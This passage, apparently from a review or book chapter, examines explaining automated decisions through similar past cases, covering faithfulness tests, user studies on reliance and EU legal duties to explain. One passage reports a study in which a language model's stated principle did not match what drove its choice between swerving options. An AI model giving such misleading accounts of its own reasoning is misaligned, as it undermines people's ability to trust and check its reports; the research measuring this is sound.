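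They could do this because most ineligible applicants failed several conditions at once. A network that checks only four conditions correctly rejects the 800 applicants designed to fail one of those four. It also rejects about 375 of the other 400, because they happen to fail one of the four too. That leaves about 25 mistakes among 2,400 applicants, an accuracy of about 99%. On new applicants who failed exactly one condition, the networks were only 72% to 77% accurate.

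In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern software and added larger training sets. They also measured performance on applicants whose eligibility depended only on age and sex, or only on distance and patient type. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over 50 runs for networks with one hidden layer.

| Training data | Ordinary applicants | Failing at most one condition | Only age and sex matter | Only distance and patient type matter |
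|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, random failures | 99 | 72 | 52 | 50 |
| 50,000, random failures | 99.8 | 81 | 60 | 64 |
| 2,400, single failures | 96 | 91 | 86 | 86 |
| 50,000, single failures | 99.6 | 99 | 99 | 97 |

The scores of 52 and 50 are no better than guessing. Always answering "not eligible" would score 57.5 on the age and sex test. In the second and third rows, the network with the better ordinary accuracy did much worse on both conditions, so someone choosing between the two by accuracy would pick the wrong one.

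The networks could learn these two conditions. They scored at least 98% on both when Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and the irrelevant attributes. But training on random failures did little to make them learn all six.

Steging and colleagues found something similar with a real law. Under Dutch tort law, a person must repair damage only if, among other things, the harmful act can be attributed to them. Their formalised version of the law uses ten yes-or-no facts, which give 1,024 possible combinations. After training on 500 examples, the networks scored 98% to 99% on ordinary test cases. They were then tested on cases where every other condition was met and only attribution was in doubt. When the act could not be attributed to the person, the correct output was 0, but the three-layer networks gave an average of 0.875. Only 16 of the 912 combinations with no duty to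 repair fail on attribution alone, so a typical training set would have contained about four such examples.

These results are a serious problem for anyone who infers factors from the data alone. Suppose a benefit office uses one of Bench-Capon's original networks, and the network refuses a 40-year-old who is not the patient's spouse. The training data will show that people under pensionable age never qualify, so someone comparing the case with similar past cases could easily give age as a reason. That reason would fit the data but misdescribe the network, which would have approved the same 40-year-old if they had been married to the patient.

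Replacing the training labels with the network's own outputs would hardly help, because the labels and outputs differ in only about one case in a hundred. The revealing cases are people who meet every condition except the one on age, and the original data contained very few of them. Bench-Capon suggests that real claims may be more informative than the random ones, because people tend to apply only if they have some chance of qualifying, so they are more likely to fail on one or two conditions. That seems plausible for loans too, but an outsider cannot tell how far it holds without already knowing the conditions.

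Precedents can also fail to recover a rule that was applied perfectly. Van Woerkom and colleagues used a version of the welfare data in which eligibility depended only on age, sex, distance and patient type. Living further away helps some applicants and hurts others, so distance has no fixed direction. They used statistics to assign it one anyway, and a single refused applicant then forced a refusal in every possible case. On the full data, the coefficients for distance were so close to zero (0.001 by one method and −0.01 by the other) that they attribute its assigned direction to chance. When they removed distance, patient type and sex and relabelled the cases by the simplified rule, every case was consistent.

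In *Rationale discovery and explainable AI* (2021), Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied SHAP and LIME to networks of this kind and concluded that neither high accuracy nor good detection of relevant features guarantees a sound rationale. For example, a network that Bench-Capon retrained on single failures used age and sex and correctly separated men and women by five years, but accepted women from 45 and men from 50. Naming age as a factor would have been correct, but would still have left a 50-year-old woman badly misinformed about the rule.

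### Agreement between a reconstruction and the system

The most common test of a reconstruction is how often it agrees with the system, but high agreement can prove little about which factors the system used. In Bench-Capon's experiment, the networks agreed with the true rule on about 99% of ordinary applicants, even though the rule used six conditions and the networks effectively used only four.

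A reconstruction may also agree closely with a system on average and still miss the important part of its behaviour. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then trained a linear model to copy it. The copy accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions. But it accounted for only 67% of the variation in actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for an ordinary linear model trained directly on the costs. Whatever made the network better than a simple model was in the small part of its behaviour that the copy missed.

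Eshbaugh measured how well the copy predicted real costs, not how faithfully it described the network. A faithful copy of a bad model should predict badly. Still, the result is a reason not to read 92% agreement as 92% of the explanation. If F's refusal depended on an unusual combination of facts, a rule that matches the lender's system for nearly everyone else could be wrong about her.

The remedy is to measure agreement on cases where the possible explanations predict different outcomes. Steging and colleagues recommend first checking that a system is accurate enough to be worth examining, then having experts design test cases for particular conditions and comparing the system's outputs with the correct ones. In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023), they applied this method to cases generated from an expert model of Article 6 of the European Convention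 on Human Rights. Even with imperfect data, they used the results to design better training examples and improve the models' rationales. But the method works only for conditions that someone has thought to test, so an expert who did not know about the distance condition would not have discovered that the networks ignored it.

### Changing an inferred factor

A more direct test is to change a factor that the reconstruction names and see whether the output changes. Precedents are a good source of claims to test this way. For example, citing C suggests that a higher income would not have changed F's outcome, and the analyst can check this by raising F's income to C's level and querying the system again.

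In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of check for explanations written by a language model. Their program splits a draft explanation into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones by editing the situation and running the system again. It keeps claims that pass, removes or rewrites claims that fail, and drops or qualifies the rest. They used it on agents trained to play Crafter, a survival game. To test the claim that an agent made a stone pickaxe to get iron, for example, the program can remove the iron and check whether the agent still makes the pickaxe.

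To score the final explanations, Kim and colleagues had another language model use each one to predict what the agent would do in edited situations, then compared the predictions with what the agent did. Checked explanations led to correct predictions 46% of the time, compared with 20% for the best alternative, which simply displayed the output of several explanation tools. Unchecked explanations from the same program led to correct predictions 17% of the time, although they scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency. Asking the language model to reflect on its own draft, without testing it against the agent, raised the share of correct predictions to 18%.

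The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because both the method and the scoring check claims by editing situations. The tests can also be easier for an explanation that makes a few simple claims than for one that describes the agent's whole strategy. Even so, the gap between fluency and faithfulness is a good reason not to judge a reconstruction by how convincing it sounds.

Changing one factor at a time can give the wrong answer when a decision has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose the lender's system refuses anyone with both low income and high debt, and anyone with both short tenure and a missed payment. F has all four problems, so correcting any one of them still leaves her refused because of the other pair. A careless analyst would conclude that none of the four mattered. Bench-Capon avoided this by starting from applicants who met all the other conditions. That method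 shows whether a system uses a factor at all, but to explain F's refusal the analyst would have to change several of her facts together.

Edited cases can also be unrealistic. An applicant with F's short tenure and a very high income may be unlike anyone in the training data, and the system's answer may then reflect how it handles strange inputs more than why it refused F.

### Predicting the system's other outputs

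If an explanation is faithful, it should help someone predict what the system will do with similar inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this idea to test how well language models explain their own answers. They gave a second model one question and the first model's answer, and asked it to predict the first model's answer to a related question. It made the prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

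gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If people could predict 70% of a lender's other decisions without an explanation and 79% with one, the gain would be 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, which newer models have since replaced. The 7,000 pairs of questions covered subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped the five models making predictions, with gains of 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five got the answer wrong.

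In one of these, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle justified the first answer but evidently had not determined it.

They also compared each model's explanations with those of other models that had given the same answer. The outside explanations were less useful for predicting the first model's behaviour, even when the outside model was stronger. This is discouraging for reconstruction, since an outsider explaining a lender's refusal is in a similar position. However, the outside models might have done better with an archive of the first model's decisions, which they did not have.

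The usefulness of this test depends heavily on which related questions are chosen. Questions that differ from the original in only one feature may not reveal how features interact, but if they differ too much, the predictor may need knowledge that no explanation of the first answer could supply. Mayne and colleagues kept the questions realistic by using real records that differed in at most two features. But factors that usually occur together may rarely vary separately in real records. If most people with high debts also have low incomes, telling someone that a lender bases its decisions on debt could help them predict those decisions even if the lender actually uses income minus debt.

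Good predictions can also come from general knowledge. Someone who knows that lenders dislike debt can guess many decisions without any explanation. Kim and colleagues found that familiar datasets make it hard to separate explaining a particular model from knowing the right answer to the task, so they built their test around a game with three agents that had different goals. Mayne and colleagues deal with the problem by subtracting the accuracy achieved without the explanation.

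### Why the tests disagree

These tests can give opposite results for the same two explanations, even when carried out correctly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this for three established measures. Two of them are *sufficiency*, which measures how well the output is preserved when only the named factors remain, and *comprehensiveness*, which measures how much the output changes when those factors are removed.

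F's four problems show how these two can conflict. Suppose removing a problem means replacing it with a value the lender doesn't object to.

| Explanation of F's refusal | If only these problems remain | If these problems are removed |
|---|---|---|
| Low income and high debt | refused | refused |
| High debt and short tenure | approved | approved |

The first explanation does better on sufficiency, because a low income and a high debt are enough for a refusal. The second does better on comprehensiveness, because F would have got the loan without her high debt and short tenure. A test that asked people to predict the outcomes of applicants who differed from F in only one of the four facts would favour neither explanation, since the system would refuse all of them.

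The third measure, *infidelity*, applies to explanations that give each factor a weight. It compares the change in the system's score that the weights predict with the actual change, and averages the squared errors over many altered inputs. The analyst estimated a weight of 0.45 for debt, so halving F's debt should lower her refusal score by 0.135. If the score actually fell by 0.30, the squared error would be about 0.027. An explanation can name the right factors and still do badly on this measure if its weights are wrong.

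Shanklin and colleagues describe each test by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what result counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves these choices open, and that the tests therefore assess different claims about the system, which is why they disagree. The right choice depends on what the explanation is for. If F wants to know what to change before she reapplies, comprehensiveness is closer to what she needs. An auditor who suspects that the lender automatically refuses people with low incomes and high debts would want to know whether those two facts are enough for a refusal.

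Some tests are still better than others for a given purpose, and a lender could abuse the freedom to choose between them. If it chooses the test after seeing the results, it can probably find one that its explanation passes. This would be harder if the explanation had to state its claim precisely first. A single query can refute "we would have approved you with a debt of 0.45", while "your debt was a factor" is compatible with almost any result.

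Asking experts whether they agree with the factors is another kind of test. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) uses both faithfulness measures and the judgement of legal experts to evaluate passages extracted to explain predictions about the European Court of Human Rights. As the title indicates, the experts disagreed with the explanations. Their disagreement might mean that the extraction method misdescribed the model, or that it correctly described a model with poor legal reasons. *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (2024) compares the precedents that several models relied on with those that human judges used, and uses the results to question the models' practical value. An explanation that replaced the models' precedents with the judges' would have looked better to lawyers but hidden the models'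 fault.

### What each kind of access permits

The strongest tests need the ability to query the system, and an archive is a limited substitute for it.

| Access | What someone can test |
|---|---|
| Own file and a letter | Whether the facts in the letter are correct |
| Archive of past decisions | Whether the decisions are consistent, how well a proposed rule fits decisions not used to find it, and what happened to people who differ in one factor |
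| Training data | Whether the recorded outcomes depend on a factor, and whether there were enough examples for a system to learn it |
| Queries | Agreement on new cases, the effect of changing factors, single-condition test cases and predictions of other outputs |
| Internals | The effect of changing internal signals and, with the training data as well, training influence |

An archive sometimes contains a past case that shows how the system would have responded to a query an analyst would like to make. B's outcome shows what the system would have decided for F with half her debt, provided the same system decided both cases from the recorded features alone. But nobody in the lender's records differs from F only in income, so no single case can show the effect of changing her income alone. Training data without the system is even weaker evidence. Bench-Capon's data can show that age mattered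 to the outcomes, but not that the networks trained on that data ignored age.

Prakken and Ratsma assume more access to the system than their method uses. Someone who can choose the system's inputs as well as observe its outputs can present an argument and also test whether its factors affect the output. The Dutch police staff who had a classifier but not its training data could have done this test by changing a case and running the classifier on it again.

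F has only her file and a letter. She could reduce her debt and reapply, but this would be a slow and expensive way to make a single query, and the lender might have changed its system in the meantime. The lender could rerun her application with an income of 0.70 in a few seconds and tell her the result without revealing its model or any other customer's file.

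## What similar cases do to the judgement of the people who see them

F's lender could send her the file of applicant A with the name removed. She might then decide that the refusal was right, come to trust the lender's system with other decisions, or be able to guess what it would do with a different application. A loan officer who read the two files side by side might also make a better decision about whether to overrule the system. Researchers have measured all four effects, and a case can produce some of them without the others.

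### Conviction and trust

People find cases convincing. For *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003) built a program that predicts blood alcohol from similar past drinkers. *Cases are King*, by Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, reports that people saw predictions with a past case, with a rule or with no explanation, and rated how convincing they were. The cases scored significantly higher than the rules.

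Similar cases may convince a person without teaching them anything about the system. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) found that people grasped the idea of a similar example immediately, even though the examples revealed very little about how the system decided. Participants compared the cases and made up a decision process for themselves. One said that a similar example "made me trust on an emotional level". F would also be making up a decision process if she read A's file and concluded that the lender objects to high debts.

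Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle (2005), in *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right*, added to the retrieved case a short text about how its features bear on the prediction and an estimate of how likely the prediction was to be correct. In a preliminary test with users, it mattered that the program was right, and notes of caution seemed to damage confidence when a prediction was uncertain. The program gave these warnings when it was more likely to be wrong, and their purpose is to lower confidence in those predictions somewhat. Designing only to instil confidence, the aim in the paper's title, would mean removing them.

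### When the cases support a mistake

A similar case can also make a wrong answer look better. Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, tested a twin system on 349 people in two experiments. Participants saw handwritten digits with a neural network's classification of each, and rated each classification's correctness from 1 to 5. Some also saw the three training images that the twin had retrieved, while the others saw three unrelated digits with their labels. In one example, the network had misclassified a 6 as a 0, and the twin retrieved training images labelled 0 that looked like 6s.

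The retrieved images made no difference to the ratings of correct classifications, but they raised the ratings of wrong ones. The average went from 1.62 to 1.82 in the first experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the second. These are small changes near the bottom of the scale, so people still thought the classifications were wrong. But they could read the digits for themselves. Someone less sure of the right answer, such as a loan officer judging whether F will repay, might be easier to sway.

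The higher ratings could also reflect understanding. Ford and colleagues suggest that the images show the network working consistently from badly labelled data. A participant who gave a slightly higher rating may have meant that she could see why the network made the mistake. That understanding would help an engineer repair the system, but the ratings don't show whether a participant understood the mistake or was misled.

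The images did not affect people's trust in the system as a whole. That trust depended on how often the network was wrong, and people who saw errors in 3% of the classifications trusted it more than those who saw errors in 30% or 60%. Oddly, people who saw more errors also rated each error as more correct. Ford and colleagues conclude that the cases change how people see individual errors without explaining away the system's failures overall. F, however, sees only one decision, so she has no error rate to weigh against a persuasive precedent.

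### Predicting what the system will do

Asking people to predict a system's other decisions is a test of faithfulness, but it also separates those who understand the system from those who only feel that they do. Adhikari, Tax and colleagues (2019) measured both actual and felt understanding in *LEAFAGE*. They asked people to imagine that they were looking for a house and had a program that classified houses as high or low in value. The results come from the 86 participants who passed the attention checks.

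Each participant saw 40 houses. The program's answer appeared either alone or with an explanation, which was a chart of how much each feature mattered, a set of similar houses, or both. The similar houses came from the program's training data and included houses from both the high and the low class. Participants then rated the explanation and guessed the program's answer for another, similar house.

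| Explanation | Felt they understood (1–5) | Felt more confident (1–5) | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.66 | 3.52 | 8.40 |
| Feature chart | 3.92 | 3.68 | 7.20 |
| Similar houses | 4.07 | 3.98 | 8.83 |
| Both | 4.13 | 3.98 | 8.56 |

The forty houses were divided among four kinds of explanation, ten for each, so the guesses are presumably scored out of ten. People felt significantly better informed when shown similar houses than when given no explanation, but their guesses were not significantly better. The feature chart made people feel they understood more, but it made their guesses significantly worse.

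The test may have been too easy to reveal a benefit. People with no explanation already scored 8.40, and because the second house resembled the first, repeating the program's first answer was probably a good strategy. Adhikari and colleagues suspect this too and suggest a harder test. Even so, if the study had measured only how well people felt they understood, both kinds of explanation would have appeared clearly successful.

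### Following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong

To decide well with a system's help, a person has to accept its good advice and reject its bad advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) measured both in 274 people who identified birds in photographs. Participants had a reference picture of each species. They named each bird, saw the system's suggestion and could then change their answer. The system was right about seven of the 12 birds.

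One group saw only the suggestion. Another also saw which pixels had contributed most to it. A third saw the two training photographs closest to the new one in the network's internal representation, and a fourth saw these photographs with the important pixels marked.

| Shown with the suggestion | Final accuracy | Wrong answers changed to the system's right one | Right answers kept when the system was wrong |
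|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Important pixels | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar photographs | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

People who saw similar photographs seem to have followed the system more often, whether it was right or wrong. Taken together, the two groups with photographs were significantly more likely than the group with no explanation to switch from a correct answer to the system's wrong one. They were also significantly more likely than the group with marked pixels to adopt the system's correct answers. The two tendencies roughly cancelled out. People who saw the photographs alone improved on their first answers by 7.3 percentage points, and people who saw no explanation improved by 7.2.

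If the system were right 95% of the time, the same willingness to follow it would probably raise accuracy. The gain would come from the system making fewer mistakes, and people would be no better at noticing the ones it still made.

Casolin and colleagues also asked participants to guess the system's suggestion for four new images from the explanation alone. When the suggestion was wrong and both retrieved photographs showed the suggested species, participants who saw photographs guessed it about 34 percentage points more often than those who saw marked pixels. So cases can make a system's errors easier to predict without making people better at rejecting them. Casolin and colleagues point out that working out which species the system suggested is different from knowing why it suggested that species.

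Expertise may not protect people much from misleading examples. Casolin and colleagues cite another bird experiment, by Morrison and colleagues, in which experts were more susceptible than others to wrong suggestions supported by matching examples. They also cite a study by Humer and colleagues in which examples instead helped people identify wrong advice.

### Showing the system's record on similar cases

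Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, got better results with a display that included more information. Most of their 26 participants had experience with machine learning. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography.

Each participant made 16 decisions alone, then made them again with the system's prediction and an explanation, thinking aloud as they went. For eight of the decisions, the explanation was a set of feature weights. For the other eight, it was the two most similar training cases, each with the system's prediction for that case and the true answer. The system was right on ten of the 16.

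Across both tasks, people were right about 61% of the time alone, 63% with feature weights and 71% with similar cases. The system alone was right 62.5% of the time. When the system was right, people gave the correct answer 114 times out of 130 with either kind of explanation. The difference came entirely from cases the system got wrong, where people gave the correct answer 34 times out of 78 with similar cases and 16 times out of 78 with feature weights.

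The counts that Chen and colleagues give for those 78 decisions also show when the similar cases helped.

| System's predictions for the two similar cases | Decisions | Right when deciding alone | Right with the prediction and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 33 | 13 | 9 |
| One right, one wrong | 22 | 10 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 23 | 15 | 20 |

When the system had been wrong about both similar cases, people usually overruled it, and some corrected their own earlier mistakes. This was a reliable warning sign, because the system was then always wrong about the case being judged too. In the other two rows, people did worse than they had done alone, so showing the similar cases also helped to hide some of the system's errors.

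Casolin and colleagues left out the true answers and the system's predictions for the similar photographs to avoid giving that group extra information, which probably partly explains why their results were less encouraging. Another possible reason is that thinking aloud made Chen and colleagues' participants examine the cases more carefully than they otherwise would have. Their group was also small, the improvement on the income task was only marginally significant, and nobody saw the system's predictions without an explanation.

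The results fit a broader account of overreliance, the failure to correct a system's wrong predictions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking a system against the benefit, so explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking easier. A similar case can be easy to read but still be a poor check on the system. A loan officer can learn from A's file that the lender refused someone like F, but not whether either refusal was sensible. The officer could notice two failed predictions on similar applicants in a few seconds, and would then have a reason to look again.

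But a lender would have trouble building this display. It knows whether B repaid, but it refused A and C, so it never found out whether they would have repaid and cannot tell whether the system was right about them. A hospital that later confirms its diagnoses knows the true answer for many more of its past cases.

### Showing a case with the opposite outcome

An opposing case is a past case that came out the other way, so showing one requires no record of the system's mistakes. Gates and colleagues tested opposing cases at Indiana University with 89 people, about 90% of whom had a background in science or engineering. Each participant judged 12 predictions by a program about whether a drinker was over the driving limit. The program was itself case-based and predicted from the most similar past drinker.

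Participants saw that drinker alone, with a table comparing the two people, with the same comparison written in sentences, or alongside the most similar drinker on the other side of the limit. They rated whether the explanation helped them assess the decision, whether it was convincing and whether they would trust the system in future. They gave the display with the opposing case the lowest ratings. The significant differences ranged from about 0.25 to 0.40 points on five-point scales. Some participants also answered the program's questions one at a time, which let them follow its search for the similar case, but this had no effect on the ratings.

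Gates and colleagues had expected the opposing case to help and describe its effect as detrimental. But they had chosen the 12 drinkers so that the program was wrong about half of them, and they did not tell the participants this. People should trust a program less if it is right only half the time. The test of the opposing case is whether it lowered the ratings of wrong predictions more than those of correct ones. Gates and colleagues found that the program's errors affected the ratings overall, but they did not report this comparison for each display.

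They also describe an earlier study by Doyle and colleagues, in which an opposing case worked roughly as a safeguard should. It had little effect overall but was useful when people thought the program's recommendation was wrong.

For F, the opposing case is B, who had half F's debt and got the loan. Of the three past cases, B's is the most informative about what F could change, but it is also the most likely to make her question the refusal. A lender that chose explanations by how convincing applicants found them would probably leave B out.

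The layout matters too. Participants in the house experiment liked comparing similar houses with different values, but some found the tables hard to read or too full of information. Participants in *EUCA* asked for the cases side by side, feature by feature, and one suggested a table like the ones shops use to compare products.

### Doctors and similar patients

Doctors can bring their own knowledge to a comparison, and the best past case to show them may depend on the medical problem. As Gates and colleagues describe Doyle and colleagues' study, people preferred a past patient close to the boundary between admission and discharge when the decision was whether to admit an infant with bronchiolitis, but they had no such preference for decisions about blood alcohol or an online clinic. Doyle and colleagues thought this was because bronchiolitis is more complicated, which makes it harder to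 tell whether each difference between patients is a reason for or against admission.

Other medical studies have measured approval or acceptance. Lamy and colleagues showed a visual display of similar breast cancer cases to 11 people, who responded very positively. Du and colleagues compared explanations based on examples with ones based on feature contributions in a clinical setting, and found no significant difference in how often people accepted the recommendations. Neither result shows whether the examples led to better decisions. A doctor who accepts more recommendations may decide better or worse, depending on how many are right.

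*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at how doctors reason with information about similar patients. It studied decisions about sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues. Doctors often have to choose between fluids, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid), and guidelines do not settle every case.

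The researchers first observed six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds. They then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud while deciding how to treat four complicated patients from a hospital database, three with an AI display and one without. A neural network found the 100 past patients most similar to each patient. Depending on the display, the physicians saw how often earlier doctors had chosen each treatment, what had happened to the past patients, what was unusual about the current patient, or a recommendation.

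Seeing a treatment mentioned could be enough to change a decision. In one man's case, 19 physicians saw a display that mentioned diuretics. Of these, 12 considered the drugs, and nine of those prescribed them. Only one of the six physicians who saw no display considered diuretics. In four instances, physicians turned against their own plan after seeing that very few doctors had done the same for similar patients.

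Many of the physicians were choosing between vasopressors and fluids for a woman in her eighties. Everyone who saw that most doctors had withheld vasopressors from similar patients decided to give fluids. Her original doctors had also withheld vasopressors but had given her diuretics, which remove fluid. The original doctors may have made the worse choice, so this does not prove the physicians in the study wrong, but it shows that information about similar patients can move a whole group towards a treatment without anyone knowing whether it is the better one. Sivaraman and colleagues studied the physicians' reasoning and did not score their decisions as right or wrong.

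The physicians did not simply copy the majority. Some rejected the common treatment and explained why, which helped them settle on their own plan. When earlier doctors had disagreed, one physician took it as a sign that "there's probably not one right answer". Several were interested in having unusual features pointed out, but only after forming their own impression of the patient.

These displays summarised groups of patients, so doctors could not argue from them as they could from a single precedent. If most of 100 similar patients received no vasopressors, a doctor cannot tell from the total whether the few who did were the ones most like the current patient. Their individual records might show, for example, that they also had a weak heart, but an intensive-care doctor may not have time to read them.

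### Whether the decision seems just

People affected by a decision may also judge whether it was fair. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) studied this in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, using invented decisions about loans, car insurance, promotions and frozen bank accounts that all went against the person concerned. They compared four styles of explanation: how much each input counted, how far an input would have to change to reverse the decision, the most similar past case, and statistics about people in the same demographic groups.

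In interviews with 19 people, some objected to being judged by someone else's history. One said a lender should consider a person's ability to repay, not the "characteristics of others who couldn't pay back the loan". Another pointed out that a past employee might have performed badly for reasons that did not apply to the new one.

Two online experiments then gave different results. In one, 325 people each saw a single style of explanation or none, and the style made little difference to most of their ratings. In the other, another 65 people saw four lenders or insurers turn down the same applicant, each with a different style of explanation. When the explanation cited a past case, they rated the process as less fair and the factors as less appropriate, and in the loan cases they also thought the outcome was less deserved. The difference was clearest when compared with explanations of what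 would have reversed the decision. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who see only one style get used to it and concentrate on the facts of each case. F might never notice a problem with a case-based explanation unless she also applied to a lender that explained its refusals differently.

A second study, by Dodge and colleagues, also found that case-based explanations did worse than other kinds when people judged a model's fairness. But according to Ford and colleagues, those explanations gave statistics about identical individuals in the training data, such as the share who had reoffended, and did not describe any particular person. Participants may have been reacting to the statistics.

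A low rating for justice does not always mean the explanation is faulty. If a lender does judge applicants by the outcomes of similar people, those who object to this have correctly understood part of the process. Binns and colleagues warn that an explanation could also make a decision seem fairer than it is by exploiting people's biases.

The explanations in their experiments were also very bare. In one, an insurer denies its cheapest premium to Sarah, who is 35, drives 800 miles a month and does 20% of her driving at night. It cites Claire, a similar customer who later had an accident. But Claire drove 850 miles a month, with 25% of her trips at night, so Sarah could reply that she is the safer driver. The insurer could answer that Claire was three years older, had one more year of experience and still had an accident.

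The argument game in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* would set out an exchange of this kind, but the insurer's explanation ends with Claire's accident. People may therefore have objected because the comparison ignored obvious differences. An explanation that dealt with those differences might have seemed fairer, but Binns and colleagues did not test one.

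## Whether similar cases meet a legal duty to explain or help contest a decision

If Sarah took her insurer to court over its answer about Claire, how fair the comparison seemed would matter less than whether it met the insurer's legal obligations. Either side can use past cases in such a dispute. A lender might send F applicant A's file because the law requires it to explain why it refused her. F, or an auditor investigating complaints like hers, might instead use the lender's past decisions as evidence against it. Such evidence only has to make wrongdoing likely enough that the lender must answer it, whereas an explanation has to be true of how the lender decided.

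### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The leading European judgment on the duty to explain arose from a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, known as CK, because the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score showed very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

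An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing that decision but declined to act, although the company had disclosed nothing more. CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after CK's score, so that she could check the rest.

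The Vienna court asked the EU's Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must provide the explanation even if its system is complex. If the profile behind the refusal differed from the score CK received, the company must explain the difference too.

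The Court added that the Vienna judges could find an explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible if it told CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

### Whether a reconstruction qualifies

The Court did not consider explanations by precedent, but the words "actually applied" seem to mean that a justification alone is not enough. If the lender's system had refused F because of her postcode, a letter that cited only A would misdescribe the procedure, even if the argument from A was good. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting may have had the same fault. It was short and easy to understand, but if the Vienna court's suspicions are right, it did not describe the profile used to deny CK a contract.

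Precedents have a better chance of satisfying the remark about varied data. Prajescu and Confalonieri point out that when nobody specifies an alternative, programs typically use the most similar past case with a different outcome to show what would need to be different. For F, that case is B. If the same system decided both applications from the recorded features alone, B's approval shows that less debt would have changed F's result.

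It shows the *extent* of the change less well. Suppose the lender refuses everyone with a debt of 0.50 or more. F needed to reduce her debt by a little over 0.10, but B's file suggests a reduction of 0.30. The lender could find the real threshold by rerunning F's application with lower debts, and B's file would then add little beyond a real example. Even the threshold may not be a complete explanation, because the Court expects F to be able to understand which of her data the system used. The threshold shows that the system used her debt, but not whether it also used her postcode.

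A decision-maker that can run its own system therefore has little excuse for offering a guess based on past cases. A company that buys its scores is in a different position. The phone operator could have compared CK with its other customers and found a pattern in the refusals, but this would not have shown how Dun & Bradstreet calculated her score. In this dispute, Dun & Bradstreet had the duty to explain the score.

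Precedents could still make a true explanation easier to understand. A lender might list how much each piece of F's data contributed to her score, then show her B as an illustration. The official guidelines the Court cited recommend "real, tangible examples", but for explaining the significance and consequences of the processing, not its logic.

The argument that similar cases meet a legal duty to explain or help contest a decision is strongest when a lender's system actually decides by comparing cases. If the system copies the outcome of the nearest past applicant, as one of the methods tested on Dutch driving licences did, naming that applicant would accurately describe how it reached the decision, provided the lender also explained which data it compared and how it measured similarity.

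### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right that CK relied on covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing. If a loan officer reads the system's score and then refuses F, she may have to rely on the EU's AI Act instead. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

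You can learn almost nothing about the system's role from past cases. A, B and C would look the same in the archive whether the loan officer followed the score automatically or overruled it half the time. The cases might, however, be among the main elements of the decision. If the officer refused F because of a comparison with C, then C was part of the reasoning and the lender should mention it. C was not part of the reasoning if someone found it only after the decision.

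In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that the standard from CK's case carries over to Article 86, because both laws use the word "meaningful" and both aim to let people exercise their other rights. That reading seems reasonable, but Article 86 does not contain the phrase "logic involved", and a lender could argue that "main elements" requires less. In *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), a court in Sofia asked the Court of Justice whether Article 86 entitles a phone customer to know how a company generated automated invoices and which parameters it used.

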